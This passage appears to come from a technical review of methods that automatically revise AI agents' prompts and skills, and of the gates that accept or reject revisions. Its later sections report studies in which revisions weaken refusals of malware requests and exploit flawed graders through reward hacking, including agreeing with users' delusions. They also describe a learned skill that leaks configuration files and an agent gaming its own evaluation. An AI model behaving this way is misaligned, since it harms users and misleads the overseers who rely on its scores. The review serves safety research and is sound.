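Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. GEPA encourages this because its standard instructions for the reflecting model call for "niche and domain specific factual information". When Lumer and colleagues gave the agent those questions again, it gained only 0.090, about as much as on new topics. The memorized answers therefore had little effect on the score, and the gap between the splits probably came from selecting the prompt on a few noisily judged tasks. The optimized agent used 32% more tokens per question, though Lumer and colleagues attribute this mainly to retrieving more documents.

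*P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA to help train models, argues that a selection split filters out memorized answers because they don't help on new questions. That is true of a prompt that contains only memorized answers. But in Lumer and colleagues' run, the revisions that added answers also added useful rules about checking sources, and the program scored each revision as a whole. With the answers removed, the prompt still achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain on 100 test tasks, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

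The same run suggests that keeping a pool of prompts doesn't always matter much. GEPA found seven prompts, counting the original. The fourth scored 0.867 on the selection split, and a strict gate would have continued from it. GEPA instead went back to the third, which scored 0.795, and revised it into the winning prompt, which scored 0.874, only 0.007 higher than the fourth. The last two prompts scored below their parent, and neither led to another prompt before the budget ran out.

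### Two decisions in SkillNEO

GEPA's quick check requires an immediate gain on three tasks, but SkillNEO has no such requirement. SkillNEO develops a separate skill bundle for each task, made up of the task's skill documents and their scripts and other files. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 Mini did the tasks, proposed the changes and edited the files.

The agent first attempts the task three times with the original bundle. If all three runs get full marks, the search ends. Otherwise, it continues for up to five generations.

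1. A model compares saved runs and proposes six edits. It looks at how a child's runs differ from its parent's, and how alternative edits of the same parent differ from each other.
2. An editing step turns the proposals into complete bundles. Automatic checks look for broken scripts, missing files and answers copied from the grader.
3. The agent tries each new bundle once. The three best get two more runs each, and the incumbent gets three fresh runs.
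4. The best new bundle replaces the incumbent only if it has a higher average score. A bundle with an equal score can also win if it passes a much larger share of the individual tests. One setting additionally requires it to beat the average of the saved runs for the original bundle and for the incumbent.
5. The three fully tested new bundles become the parents of the next generation, even if all of them scored below the versions they came from.

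The program normally discards old parents, which researchers in evolutionary computing call non-elitist selection. If a generation brings no improvement, the program can return to an earlier version and revise it using evidence from later runs. It did this nine times across seven tasks.

SkillNEO recognizes a half-finished repair by comparing runs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) similarly argues that existing systems for code-writing agents use their archives only to rank versions, without learning from comparisons between related ones. Lumer and colleagues' experiments also support using detailed evidence. When they replaced GEPA's feedback on separate aspects of a report with a single score, the average change on new topics went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, though they ran each version only twice.

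SkillNEO puts a bundle into use only after a measured gain, but three runs are a weak test. Suppose the agent solves a task half the time and none of the six new bundles changes anything. There would still be about a two-thirds chance that at least one beats the incumbent in the first generation. The chance is so high because the program picks three bundles partly for a lucky first run and then counts that run in their averages.

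### A zero-scoring version that led to the final skill

One recorded search was on a gravitational-wave detection task. The agent had to clean a noisy signal and search it for a wave, and it scored zero unless its work passed all nine tests. The final bundle and its ancestors scored 0%, 0%, 33%, 0% and 100% in successive generations.

The version that scored zero in the fourth generation had passed eight of the nine tests in each of its three runs, failing only on the numerical result. One document in the bundle gave a frequency cutoff of 15 Hz for cleaning the data, and another gave a cutoff of 20 Hz for the search. In all three runs, the agent used 15 Hz for both steps.

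SkillNEO put another fourth-generation version, which scored 67%, into use. It kept the zero-scoring version as a parent, although three saved versions had higher scores. In the next generation, the model merged the two documents so that both cutoffs appeared in the same procedure, and left the program code unchanged. The agent then used the correct cutoffs in all three runs and passed every test. The version in use scored 67% again in its fresh runs, so the new bundle replaced it. In three more runs after the search ended, GPT-5.4 Mini solved the task every time, compared with none of three with the original bundle.

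A strict gate would have discarded the zero-scoring version. A run with that gate might still have reached the same result, because the version in use already worked two-thirds of the time and the model could have merged its documents instead. A finer score would also have helped, since the zero-scoring version's progress was hidden only because passing eight of nine tests counted as zero.

Across the 41 tasks that ended with a modified bundle, SkillNEO continued to edit 163 versions that had scored below the version in use at the time. Of these, 45 had a descendant that later went into use, and in 18 cases reaching that descendant took at least two more edits. Ma and colleagues present such paths as evidence for keeping weaker versions. The counts show that the search often took these paths, but not that they were necessary. After a generation without an improvement, the version in use usually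 isn't among the next parents, so the search has to continue from other versions. Some of the lower-scoring versions may also have been as good as the version in use and scored lower by chance.

### Results on the development tasks

Ma and colleagues tested SkillNEO on 86 professional tasks from SkillsBench, in fields such as software, finance and natural science. GPT-5.4 Mini's average score rose from 49.1% to 66.4%. All of the gain came from the 41 tasks with modified bundles, where the average rose from 31.5% to 67.8%. The score rose on 29 of these tasks and stayed the same on the other 12.

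The final scores on the modified tasks come from fresh runs, so the lucky runs that helped a bundle win don't inflate them. With three runs per task, the uncertainty in the 36-point gain is at most about 13 points either way, so the bundles clearly helped on these tasks. Results on individual tasks are much less reliable. On a task about software vulnerabilities, for example, the score rose from 0% to 67%, but the original bundle had also scored 67% in the runs at the start of the search.

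The fresh runs also suggest that some bundles won by luck. Of the 12 that brought no gain, 11 had beaten the incumbent on the main score during the search. One had scored 100% and led by 33 points, but in the final runs it and the original both scored 67%.

The team then gave the finished bundles to stronger models without further editing. GPT-5.6 Luna's average on the 41 modified tasks rose 10.5 points, from 63.9% to 74.4%, with 11 gains, 23 ties and 7 losses. The paper's scores for each task imply a 95% interval of about −3 to 24 points for the gain, so the benefit for similar tasks is uncertain. Luna's score changed even on more than ten of the 45 tasks that kept their original bundles, and on one it fell from 100% to 0%. GPT-5.5 gained 10.6 points, but its starting scores came from previously published results.

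Some losses came from bad rules in the new bundles. For two tasks about electricity grids, the revised skills changed how the agent calculated demand. The new formula had appeared in successful runs during development, but it was wrong. Luna used it in all six runs and failed every time. With the original skills, it had solved each task in two of three runs. GPT-5.4 Mini's score on one of the two tasks had risen from 67% to 100% with the same bundle, so a gain for one model didn't show that the new rule was correct.

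The largest gap in the evidence is that Ma and colleagues developed and tested each bundle on the same task and input files, with no separate selection or test split. Fresh runs remove the luck of a particular attempt, but they can't show whether a procedure works only for one spreadsheet or one set of measurements. Luna's results can't show this either, because Luna worked on the same files. Automatic checks removed text copied from the grader's private answers, but the model could still write rules based on what it had found in that task's files.

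It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement would remain on a new spreadsheet of the same kind. The agent used each bundle only for its own task, so it is also unknown whether the bundles would work together in one library. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

SkillNEO also does not compare its method with a search that edits only the best version under the same budget. It can use up to 78 runs per task during development, and a search with a strict gate might have found similar improvements with that many runs. The 17-point gain is evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much keeping weaker versions contributed.

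### What remains of the strict gate

GEPA and SkillNEO dispute the rule that a candidate must beat the current version before anyone may build on it. GEPA's comparison on four benchmarks is the best evidence against the rule. SkillNEO's search histories show how a rejected version can lead to a good one, but they don't show how often the rule would have missed the improvement.

Both methods still use measured performance to decide which version goes into use. This rule matters more when a program keeps more versions, because it is more likely that one of them will score well by luck. A statistical test that misses small gains also does less harm here than in PACE, because a version that fails the test can stay in development.

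A developer could therefore keep weaker versions during the search and apply a stricter test at the end. SkillNEO's results suggest that even a few extra runs would help. Luna improved by an average of 18.3 points on the 29 tasks where fresh runs confirmed a gain for GPT-5.4 Mini, but lost an average of 8.3 points on the 12 where they didn't. Ma and colleagues divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and 12 tasks are few, but a developer could have run the same check before using the bundles.

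## Approving rules from cited evidence: a study of 880 pull requests

SkillOpt, GEPA and SkillNEO all depend on tasks that a program can score. Teams using agents on live software projects rarely have such tasks, because the tests that would show whether a change is right usually don't exist yet. A gate can instead check the evidence for a proposed rule, such as repeated criticism from a code reviewer. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) tested such a gate at Lund University. The gate rejected many poorly supported rules, but the agents did no better with the rules it approved.

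### A gate that never runs the agent

The agents worked on issues (reported bugs and requested features) from the open-source Python projects sqlglot, which translates between dialects of the database language SQL, and dvc, which tracks versions of data files. For each issue, the agents produced a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. One agent planned the change, one wrote it, one reviewed it, and one dealt with the reviewer's comments. All of them ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

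The instructions for planning, writing and fixing started with 36 rules that the team wrote, and the rules could change over time. The reviewer's instructions stayed fixed and hidden from the other agents so that its comments would remain comparable.

After every ten pull requests, another agent read the plans, comments and test results and proposed adding, replacing, merging or deleting rules. Each proposal had to cite either two review comments or one comment and one entry from the log of earlier decisions. The gate for these proposals had three steps.

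1. A program checked that the cited comments existed and that the rule didn't copy the reviewer's hidden instructions. It also limited each stage to three edits per round.
2. A model checked whether the comments showed the same problem in two different changes, whether the rule contradicted others, and whether it was specific enough.
3. If the rules for one stage exceeded 3,000 tokens, the gate merged or deleted some.

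The team registered its plan before the experiment. It ran the loop twice on each project, with 100 issues and ten rounds of revision per run, which produced 400 pull requests. For each run, the agents then worked on 60 fresh issues from the project, once with the starting rules and once with that run's final rules. This added 480 pull requests, in 240 pairs. A pull request counted as resolving its issue if it passed hidden tests taken from the project developers' own fixes.

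### Results on fresh issues

The gate accepted 55 of 89 proposals. Of the 34 it rejected, eight cited comments that did not exist, 25 had too little support, and one contradicted an existing rule. The accepted rules brought no measurable benefit.

| Measure, 240 pull requests per version | Starting rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 62 | 56 |
| Review comments | 114 | 100 |
| Planning sessions stopped for going in circles | 71 | 52 |
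| Median tokens per pull request | 1.53 million | 1.57 million |

The final rules produced 5 gains and 11 regressions, a split that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). The drop in comments was also within normal variation. Two runs on sqlglot with identical starting rules received 24 and 39 comments, a larger gap than the 14-comment difference between the two versions. The planning agent got stuck less often, but this was one of ten such comparisons, and the p-value after correcting for that was 0.27.

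The results make a large improvement on these issues unlikely. If the 240 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the change in issues resolved would run from about −5.8 to +0.8 points. The true interval is somewhat wider, because both runs on a project used the same 60 issues.

But the rules had little chance to help on many of the issues. All four attempts had the same outcome on 103 of the 120 issues, and the agents failed with both versions in 173 of the 240 pairs. Better rules might have made a difference on issues of moderate difficulty. The experiment also measured each run's 10 to 15 new rules together, so the effects of a few helpful rules and a few harmful ones could have canceled out.

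The study also did not compare the gate with accepting all 89 proposals, so the rejected rules may well have been worse than the accepted ones. The result comes from one small model that wrote, judged and followed the rules. A stronger model might write more useful rules or need fewer of them.

### Why the approved rules may not have helped

The loop had very little feedback to learn from. An earlier study with four reviewers had led the team to expect about six comments per pull request, but the single reviewer in this study averaged only 0.45. Each round of ten pull requests therefore produced four or five comments, and most proposals needed two. This reviewer had stricter criteria, and the changes were smaller, with a median of 26 lines compared with 93 in the earlier study.

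The reviewer also missed most failures, commenting on only 42% of the pull requests that later failed the hidden tests. Other useful signs never reached the agent that proposed rules. For example, the program stopped 32 writing sessions because the writing agent was stuck, and none of those pull requests resolved its issue, compared with 181 of the 738 whose sessions ended normally.

With so little evidence, the agent mostly wrote general advice. In the dvc runs, 19 of the 22 new rules could have applied to any project. Most of the sqlglot rules mentioned the project's concepts, but Gullstrand Heander and colleagues judge that they mainly restated ordinary good practice. The model may already have learned much of this in training.

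The gate also did not measure a rule's effects. Two comments about the same mistake are good evidence that it recurs, but they are no evidence that a particular rule will prevent it or that the rule won't break something else. He's revisions, for example, responded to real failures but broke far more answers than they repaired.

### How many runs a measured gate would need

The team proposes re-running some of the pull requests with and without each change, and accepting only changes that improve a measured result. The number of review comments would be a poor measure because it varies so much between runs. When the agents worked on the same 119 issues twice with identical rules, the difference in comments per pull request had a standard deviation of 1.20.

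Suppose a change to the rules prevents 0.2 comments per pull request, about 40% of the average. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this drop needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 1.20}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 223$$

pairs of runs, which matches the team's estimate of about 225. One pair consists of a run with the change and a run without it, so testing a single change would take about 450 runs, half as many as the entire study. With only the ten pull requests from one round, the test could reliably detect a drop of about 0.94 comments, twice as many as the reviewer wrote on average.

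Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest re-running the pull requests whose comments a proposal cites, since the effect should be largest there. That would take fewer runs, but those pull requests also supplied the evidence for the rule, so the developer would still need fresh issues to detect overfitting.

### Gates that rely on a model's judgment

Some gates have a model compare the old and new instructions without requiring cited evidence. SkillPivot, the system Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) present in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, uses such a gate. It finds the step where a failed run went wrong and has a stronger model continue from there. If the stronger model succeeds, SkillPivot turns the difference between the two continuations into an edit. A reviewing model then gives the edited document two scores from 0 to 1, one for keeping the useful old rules and one for adding advice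 that applies beyond the failed tasks. The edit passes if both scores exceed 0.5.

SkillPivot raised average accuracy on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, from 53.2% to 59.4%. But by the end it had learned from all six groups of questions in that average. Intermediate versions scored 0.1 to 4.9 points higher than the original skills on groups SkillPivot had not yet used.

Accuracy was slightly higher without the review in some groups, so the review doesn't seem to explain these gains. Feng and colleagues argue that the review prevents a gradual decline over many rounds, but they don't measure that benefit separately. In the Tencent team's ablation, a text review also contributed less than replaying tasks.

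In *EVISKILL*, the model judging an edit has more evidence because the agent tries the edit first. Each edit links to the moments in past runs that prompted it. The program restores the situation just before such a moment, and the agent continues with the edited instructions. GPT-5.5 compares the new actions with the old ones and accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for one revision. A held-out test of 48 to 57 tasks still determines which version goes into use.

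Many edits from real runs failed this check. On the first replay, the model did not accept 21% of edits on ALFWorld, 42% on AppWorld and 43% on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments. Without the replay step, average test scores fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points with three GPT models and by 0.5 to 3.2 points with three Qwen models.

*EVISKILL* also includes evidence about the Lund gate's main requirement, that a problem appear in more than one change. Proposed corrections supported by several tasks survived replay less often than those supported by a single task: 88% versus 92% on ALFWorld, 69% versus 79% on AppWorld, and 69% versus 71% on ScienceWorld. The corrections with broader support may have faced a harder test, since the program could replay up to three situations for each. Still, the recurrence of a problem did not guarantee that the proposed correction worked.

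### Cortex: testing each rule by repeated runs

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) measures the effect of each rule directly. Cortex is a tool for the coding agent Claude Code. When a developer's session fixes something, Cortex saves the broken code, the request and an automatic check as a task the agent can repeat. It also logs every correction the developer makes. Once a correction occurs three times, or one cause explains at least two failing tasks, a model writes a single new rule or skill.

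The agent first tries the candidate on the failing tasks, twice per task with it and twice without. If it helps, the agent then tries every saved task three times with each version. Cortex keeps a candidate that meets four conditions:

- It produces at least two more successful runs than it loses.
- No task that the agent always solved now fails, even once.
- No other task loses more than one of its three runs.
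- The text entered the agent's context in at least one run.

If a candidate fails only because some task got worse, the agent repeats that task before Cortex rejects the candidate. Cortex also ignores tasks where the text never reached the agent, since any difference there must be due to chance.

Giampieri tested Cortex on a small invented project with four coding conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke, using a script to simulate the developer. Cortex kept 18 rules and skills in four separate runs. On 23 fresh tasks that tested the conventions, the success rate rose from 21.5% to 76.5%. The 95% interval for the gain was 34 to 74 points.

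These effects are far larger than the ones the Lund team was looking for. One convention was to record each change in a log, and the agent went from never doing this to passing 97% of the tasks that tested it. Three runs per task are enough to detect a change that large.

The result is good evidence for the whole system but weak evidence for its gate. A comparison with a version that kept every candidate couldn't settle whether the gate helped, because the run discarded only one candidate, and a model did so without a verdict from the gate.

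Giampieri also submitted 20 useless candidates and five harmful ones. Cortex kept none of them, but the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. The other three reached the agent, but on tasks it mostly failed anyway, where harm couldn't be detected. With one of them, the agent failed a task it had solved without it, and Cortex still reached no verdict. Cortex kept two of the four candidates known to be good.

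One weakness of the gate is that its tasks come from the same sessions as the corrections, so they are not strictly held out. In one run, Cortex approved two rules about handling money that loaded only when the agent read one of five particular files. The rules helped on the saved tasks, but they never loaded in 30 attempts at held-out money tasks, where success stayed at 26.7%.

Cortex learned nothing on structlog, a real open-source project, because the agent passed the project's tests and style checks at the first attempt in seven of eight sessions, so no correction recurred. Cost is another limit. In the invented project, the test runs cost $33 to $129 per experiment, compared with $10 to $12 for the sessions that Cortex learned from.

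### Whether agents follow accepted rules

An approved rule can fail because the agent ignores it. The Lund team tested this by planting rules with visible effects. The agents put a short comment in 65% of changed files when a rule required it, but did so for only 16% of changed functions under a similar rule. We don't know how often they followed the learned rules, because 65% of those rules were instructions to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code.

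How a candidate reaches the agent also matters. Claude Code loads a rule automatically when the agent reads a matching file, but it shows only a short description of a skill until the agent chooses to open it. In Giampieri's tests of candidates, the agent never opened the skills that were always available, in 198 attempts, but it opened skills that appeared only for matching files in 28 of 66 attempts. Testing a skill that the agent never opened measures only noise, so Cortex records what reached the agent.

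A rule may not change what the agent does, even when the agent reads it. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, had Claude Code, running on Opus 5.5, review 30 of its own finished sessions. It made 125 proposals, 101 of which responded to something that happened in the session. The researchers had the agent implement 24 of these and tested 12 changes, including one they wrote themselves, on other issues from the same projects. The agent worked on each issue five times with the change and five times without.

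In seven of the 13 tests, the agent regularly ran into the problem the change was meant to solve. The table shows how many runs still contained the unwanted action, such as using a test program that wasn't installed or re-running tests on the original code to see whether a failure was new.

| Project and change | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy: name of the right test command | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
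| Astropy: list of three tests known to fail | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy: repair tool and comparison script | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx: list of known failures, first version | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx: list of known failures, second version | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy: list of known failures for two packages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| pytest: list of three tests known to fail | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

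With only five runs each, the two Astropy differences could be due to chance. The result for the test command is much clearer. In the four cases without improvement, the agent read the new text every time, but the lists covered failures from one earlier session and didn't include the ones it met. An evidence gate might well have approved the lists, because they accurately described real failures.

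Some changes added work. One Sphinx list told the agent to treat any unlisted failure as its own fault. On an unrelated issue, four of five runs with the list included the extra check it was meant to prevent, while no runs without the list did. The median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds. The useful SymPy note also contained a line about running style checks, and the median time with that note rose from 88 to 156 seconds. No change consistently affected whether the agent solved the issue, although most aimed to save work rather than improve the solution.

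### Retiring old rules

The Lund gate never deleted a rule, because it approved no deletions and the longest set of rules reached 820 tokens, far below the 3,000-token limit that would have forced cuts. The log recorded why the gate had accepted each rule but not whether the problem later became rarer, so neither the agent nor the gate could identify the rules that had failed. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend a limit of about 400 tokens per stage and a record of each rule's predicted and observed effect.

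A rule can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures by coding agents in one repository and retested five of them with and without the fixes, on several model versions. Two of the five did not recur even without the fix. In Cortex, the four rules from one run raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success by 67 points but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only 6, and a retest showed that two of the four could be removed.

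Cortex retests a rule by removing it and repeating the tasks where it can load. It deletes the rule only if the agent had used it and did no worse without it. This test is noisy too, because each task is run only three times. Cortex kept one useless skill that the agent had never opened in the test, because two tasks happened to fail more often without it.

*SkillCycle* (2026) gives an example of a harmful rule found through a comparison. The rule concerned household tasks with two objects to move. The agent succeeded 15 times without the rule and 9 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the records, the agent put a tissue box on a table and immediately picked it up again, which makes it more plausible that the rule was to blame.

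Other systems retire rules based on a model's judgment. *When Rules Learn* (2026) describes an agent that searches for legal cases. The program prompts a model many times to decide whether to remove a rule, and which one, and removes a rule only if the model picks it often enough. This repetition protects against a single odd answer but not against a mistake the model makes consistently.

Retiring rules based on measured usefulness can remove a rule for a rare situation, because the rule looks useless until that situation occurs. Cortex therefore keeps any rule that the agent didn't use during the test. Giampieri cites a study of physical agents in which developers deleted clauses because the agents still passed their tasks without them. None of those tasks had tested safety conditions such as consent.

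## Revisions that raise the task score and weaken safety

A held-out gate protects only the behavior that its score measures. Suppose an agent's selection tasks are all ordinary programming problems, and a revision makes the agent more willing to write malware. That change doesn't lower the score, so the gate won't reject the revision because of it. Fresh tasks don't help if they are of the same kind and use the same grader.

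### Refusals lost through ordinary practice

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents' safety changed as they learned from experience. In two of the experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed. The team tested each agent on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful software, before and after it learned from experience.

One experiment used SE-Agent, which extracts strategies from its past runs and adds them to its prompt. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The other experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for a better workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and revised the workflow 20 times using programming exercises from the HumanEval benchmark.

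| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's stored strategies | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| AFlow's workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

With its strategies in the prompt, SE-Agent neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests.

AFlow's final workflow generates three answers independently, and a last step picks one. On harmful requests, that step could favor the more complete answer, even though the workflow looks harmless. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

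Neither SE-Agent nor AFlow had an acceptance test that measured safety. The study describes no acceptance test at all for SE-Agent's strategies. AFlow came closer to a held-out test, because the team searched for workflows on a separate subset and then chose the one that scored best on HumanEval's test set. That test set measured only programming ability, so it couldn't detect the loss of refusals.

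The study compares SE-Agent with an agent that has no memory, so some of the drop might come from having any long text about coding in the prompt, whatever the text recommends. When Shao and colleagues added a note to treat the memories as reference only, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. A safety note in AFlow's last step raised its refusal rate to 13.1%, but neither note restored the original level.

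Feedback from users can also reward the wrong behavior. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In 71.8% of cases on average, seven models chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this doesn't show how often an agent would build such a memory itself. One agent did build one in a simulated service job. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. A gate that scored revisions by customer ratings could accept one that encourages the same habit.

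The study also found that safety declined when models retrained on data they had generated. Those results come from changing the models' weights, so they aren't evidence about revised instructions.

### How general the problem is

Experience from benign tasks alone can weaken an agent's safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experience only from benign tasks, but the success rate of harmful requests rose sharply at first and stayed high for every model tested. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the study, attribute this to the stored experience being about carrying tasks out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a memory containing only successes can omit the refusals and corrections that show when a procedure shouldn't apply.

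The size of the effect depends heavily on which tests a study includes. In *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%) and unevolved agents failed none. The benchmark therefore appears to favor cases that unevolved agents handle safely. The gap was much smaller across all the candidate cases, where evolved agents failed 32% and unevolved agents failed 24%.

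Agents can also learn unsafe procedures from malicious tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, mixed nine malicious tasks with nine benign ones, let each agent update its skills, and then gave it three new benign tasks. For example, an agent might save a git script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and later install it for a user who asked only for the standard scripts. In 15 of the 21 combinations of agent and learning method, some harm carried over to the new tasks. Success on benign tasks during learning also rose in 15 combinations, so comparing task scores alone would miss much of the risk.

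SkillOpt, one of the methods, carried over no harm with any of the four agents. It's unclear whether its held-out gate was active in these runs, so the result isn't good evidence for the gate.

### A flaw that every split shares

Some scores are wrong rather than incomplete, and then the gate favors harmful revisions. Let $q(c)$ be the true quality of the instructions $c$, and $b(c)$ the average extra credit the agent earns through a flaw in the scoring. As the selection split grows, the measured score approaches $q(c)+b(c)$. The gate will then accept a candidate $c'$ that lowers true quality whenever

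$$b(c')-b(c)>q(c)-q(c').$$

Adding tasks to the split reduces the error from chance but leaves $b$ unchanged, so the gate becomes more likely to accept an edit whose measured gain comes from the flaw.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA with three deliberately flawed scoring rules. One used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and on those questions it gave credit only for the hinted answer. Under this rule, an agent that knows 80% of the answers would score 40% if it ignored the hints. Following them would raise its score to 90% but lower its true accuracy from 80% to 40%. The same would happen on any fresh set of questions with such hints.

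In the second setting, the agent earned credit for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, it had to connect words through common phrases and criticize its own answer, but honest criticism could lead the grader to mark the answer wrong. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 revised the prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks. Optimizing the prompts generally raised the flawed score and the rate of exploitation on held-out tasks, while true quality fell.

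Similar behavior also occurs without planted flaws like these. A self-modifying coding agent has gamed its own evaluation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports of models exploiting visible tests, cached answers and evaluation timers.

### What a reader of the prompt can find

An exploit in a prompt is easier to find than one in a model's weights. When GEPA's prompts caused frequent exploitation, they often described the exploit in detail. A model that read these prompts detected exploitation more reliably than one that read the reasoning of models trained on the same flawed scores.

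The evidence about human readers is indirect. Two people labeled 120 examples each to check the model judges, which agreed with them on 88% of labels. The experiment didn't test whether a person who didn't know about the flaw would notice it in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll also had a model delete the exploit from finished prompts, which reduced exploitation and raised true quality. In the main version of that test, they told the model what to delete.

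In most runs, the revising model was explicitly asked to look for exploits, because the models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. Ordinary optimization might therefore find fewer exploits.

Someone reading the text can also miss the problem, because a few prompts caused exploitation indirectly. In an early version of the word task, the agent rarely criticized itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts did not have to discourage criticism. The Tencent gate's review for unsafe advice would also miss an innocuous text that changes behavior in an unexpected way.

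### Adding a safety check to the gate

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on a health assistant called Kicker, describes a gate that measures safety separately from task performance. The agent handles a simulated inbox in which some emails try to get private information or commit the owner to a deal. A revised prompt must not perform worse on the tasks, though some decline is allowed if the revision lowers cost. Its measured risk must also be below a fixed limit and no higher than the current prompt's.

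The team tested two deliberately risky edits, one encouraging more initiative and the other adding pressure to clear the inbox. Across three models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 on risk and eight on usefulness. With Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without the gate would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other.

This is good evidence that the gate can reject risky edits, but a gate that rejected everything would have done almost as well. None of the 20 automatic repairs in this experiment passed verification. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, one repair did pass and reduced violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none. A single handwritten rule about the owner's authority did the same.

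Safety checks can also make an agent less useful. Mao and colleagues compared several ways of managing skills for the agent OpenClaw, averaging the results across two learning methods.

| How the system managed skills | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| By usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| With safety checks | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| With safety checks and a test on benign tasks | 5.3% | 52.0% |

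Managing skills by usefulness alone removed most of the harm, perhaps because many unsafe skills were also poor ones. The safety checks removed more, but the drop from 8.0% to 4.0% was only six tasks out of 150, and the loss of useful work was much larger.

### Sports Agent

Alibaba's Sports Agent answers sports questions in a live product. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each edit separately before testing the edits together.

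1. The program waits until several distinct cases support the same repair. A model then writes a limited edit, along with a list of behaviors from successful cases that it must preserve.
2. A separate model audits the text for unsupported rules, copied examples and contradictions.
3. The agent runs with and without the edit. The program compares gains on the target cases with losses on other tasks and on the protected behaviors.
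4. The program combines the edits that pass and runs the new version on held-out questions. It accepts the version only if the average gain exceeds the noise threshold, an allowance for variation in the scores.
5. It may then merge or retire old rules, provided that the score falls by no more than a set tolerance.

One accepted edit made the agent more cautious. The old prompt let the agent answer from memory if it believed it knew the answer. In one case, it found no information about a basketball player's trip to China but still asserted that he hadn't traveled with his team. The new prompt required it to search first and state what the evidence didn't cover. The average score on held-out questions rose from 65.3 to 71.1. This caution could raise the score because the score includes factual accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence.

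The second edit added an instruction to include playoff games when a user asks about a player's whole career, and it raised the score on related questions by 9.3 points. Chen and colleagues describe only these two accepted edits in detail. They don't report how many edits were rejected or compare the gate with a version that lacks the audit, the replay or the noise threshold. Their ablation concerns training data for a separate database model, so the paper doesn't show how many bad edits the gate stopped or which check mattered most.

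The score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0 over 30 versions. It peaked at 89.5 in version 19 and fell several times, so the gate didn't prevent every decline. The product's factual score also rose by 10.5 points, but that upgrade changed the database model's weights as well as the instructions.

The protected behaviors come from cases where the agent succeeded, so they aren't a safety test and may not cover a danger the agent has never met. The clean-up step could also let the score decline slowly, because it compares each version with the one just before it. In ten rounds without an accepted improvement, the score could fall by up to ten times the tolerance.

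### Safety tests for repeated use

A safety test can become another selection split if the developer keeps using it to choose revisions. If a loop revises the agent until it refuses the same 20 dangerous requests, the agent may learn to refuse those requests and few others. The developer therefore needs to divide the safety cases into training, selection and test splits too.

*Safe Personal RSI* partly follows this design. The team excluded 13 of its 28 attacks from the revision loop. When the team applied a repair developed on one Qwen model to another, violations on the excluded attacks fell from 29 to 5 in 39 runs. On the other 15 attacks, they fell from 29 to 10 in 45 runs. These results show no sign of overfitting, but the team had used every type of attack during earlier development, so the excluded attacks weren't entirely new.

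The model that writes revisions should learn as little as possible about the acceptance cases. Telling it only whether a revision was accepted reveals less than showing it a transcript of the failure. The Ladder similarly limits what competitors learn by hiding small changes in their scores. New cases should also replace old ones regularly. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends adversarial tests, tests on both hazardous and benign tasks, and an evaluator other than the model that proposed the change. Without benign tasks, an agent could pass by refusing everything. The Kicker experiments included only one case in which the owner had authorized the agent to share private information.

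Safety should be a separate condition for acceptance. If a developer simply adds it to the task score, a large gain in performance can compensate for a loss of safety. The test should also require evidence that any increase in violations is small, because a test with few cases will often find no difference even when there is one. Let $\hat v(c)$ be the measured rate of violations. A suitable rule accepts $c'$ only if

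$$\hat v(c')-\hat v(c_0)+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}\le\delta,$$

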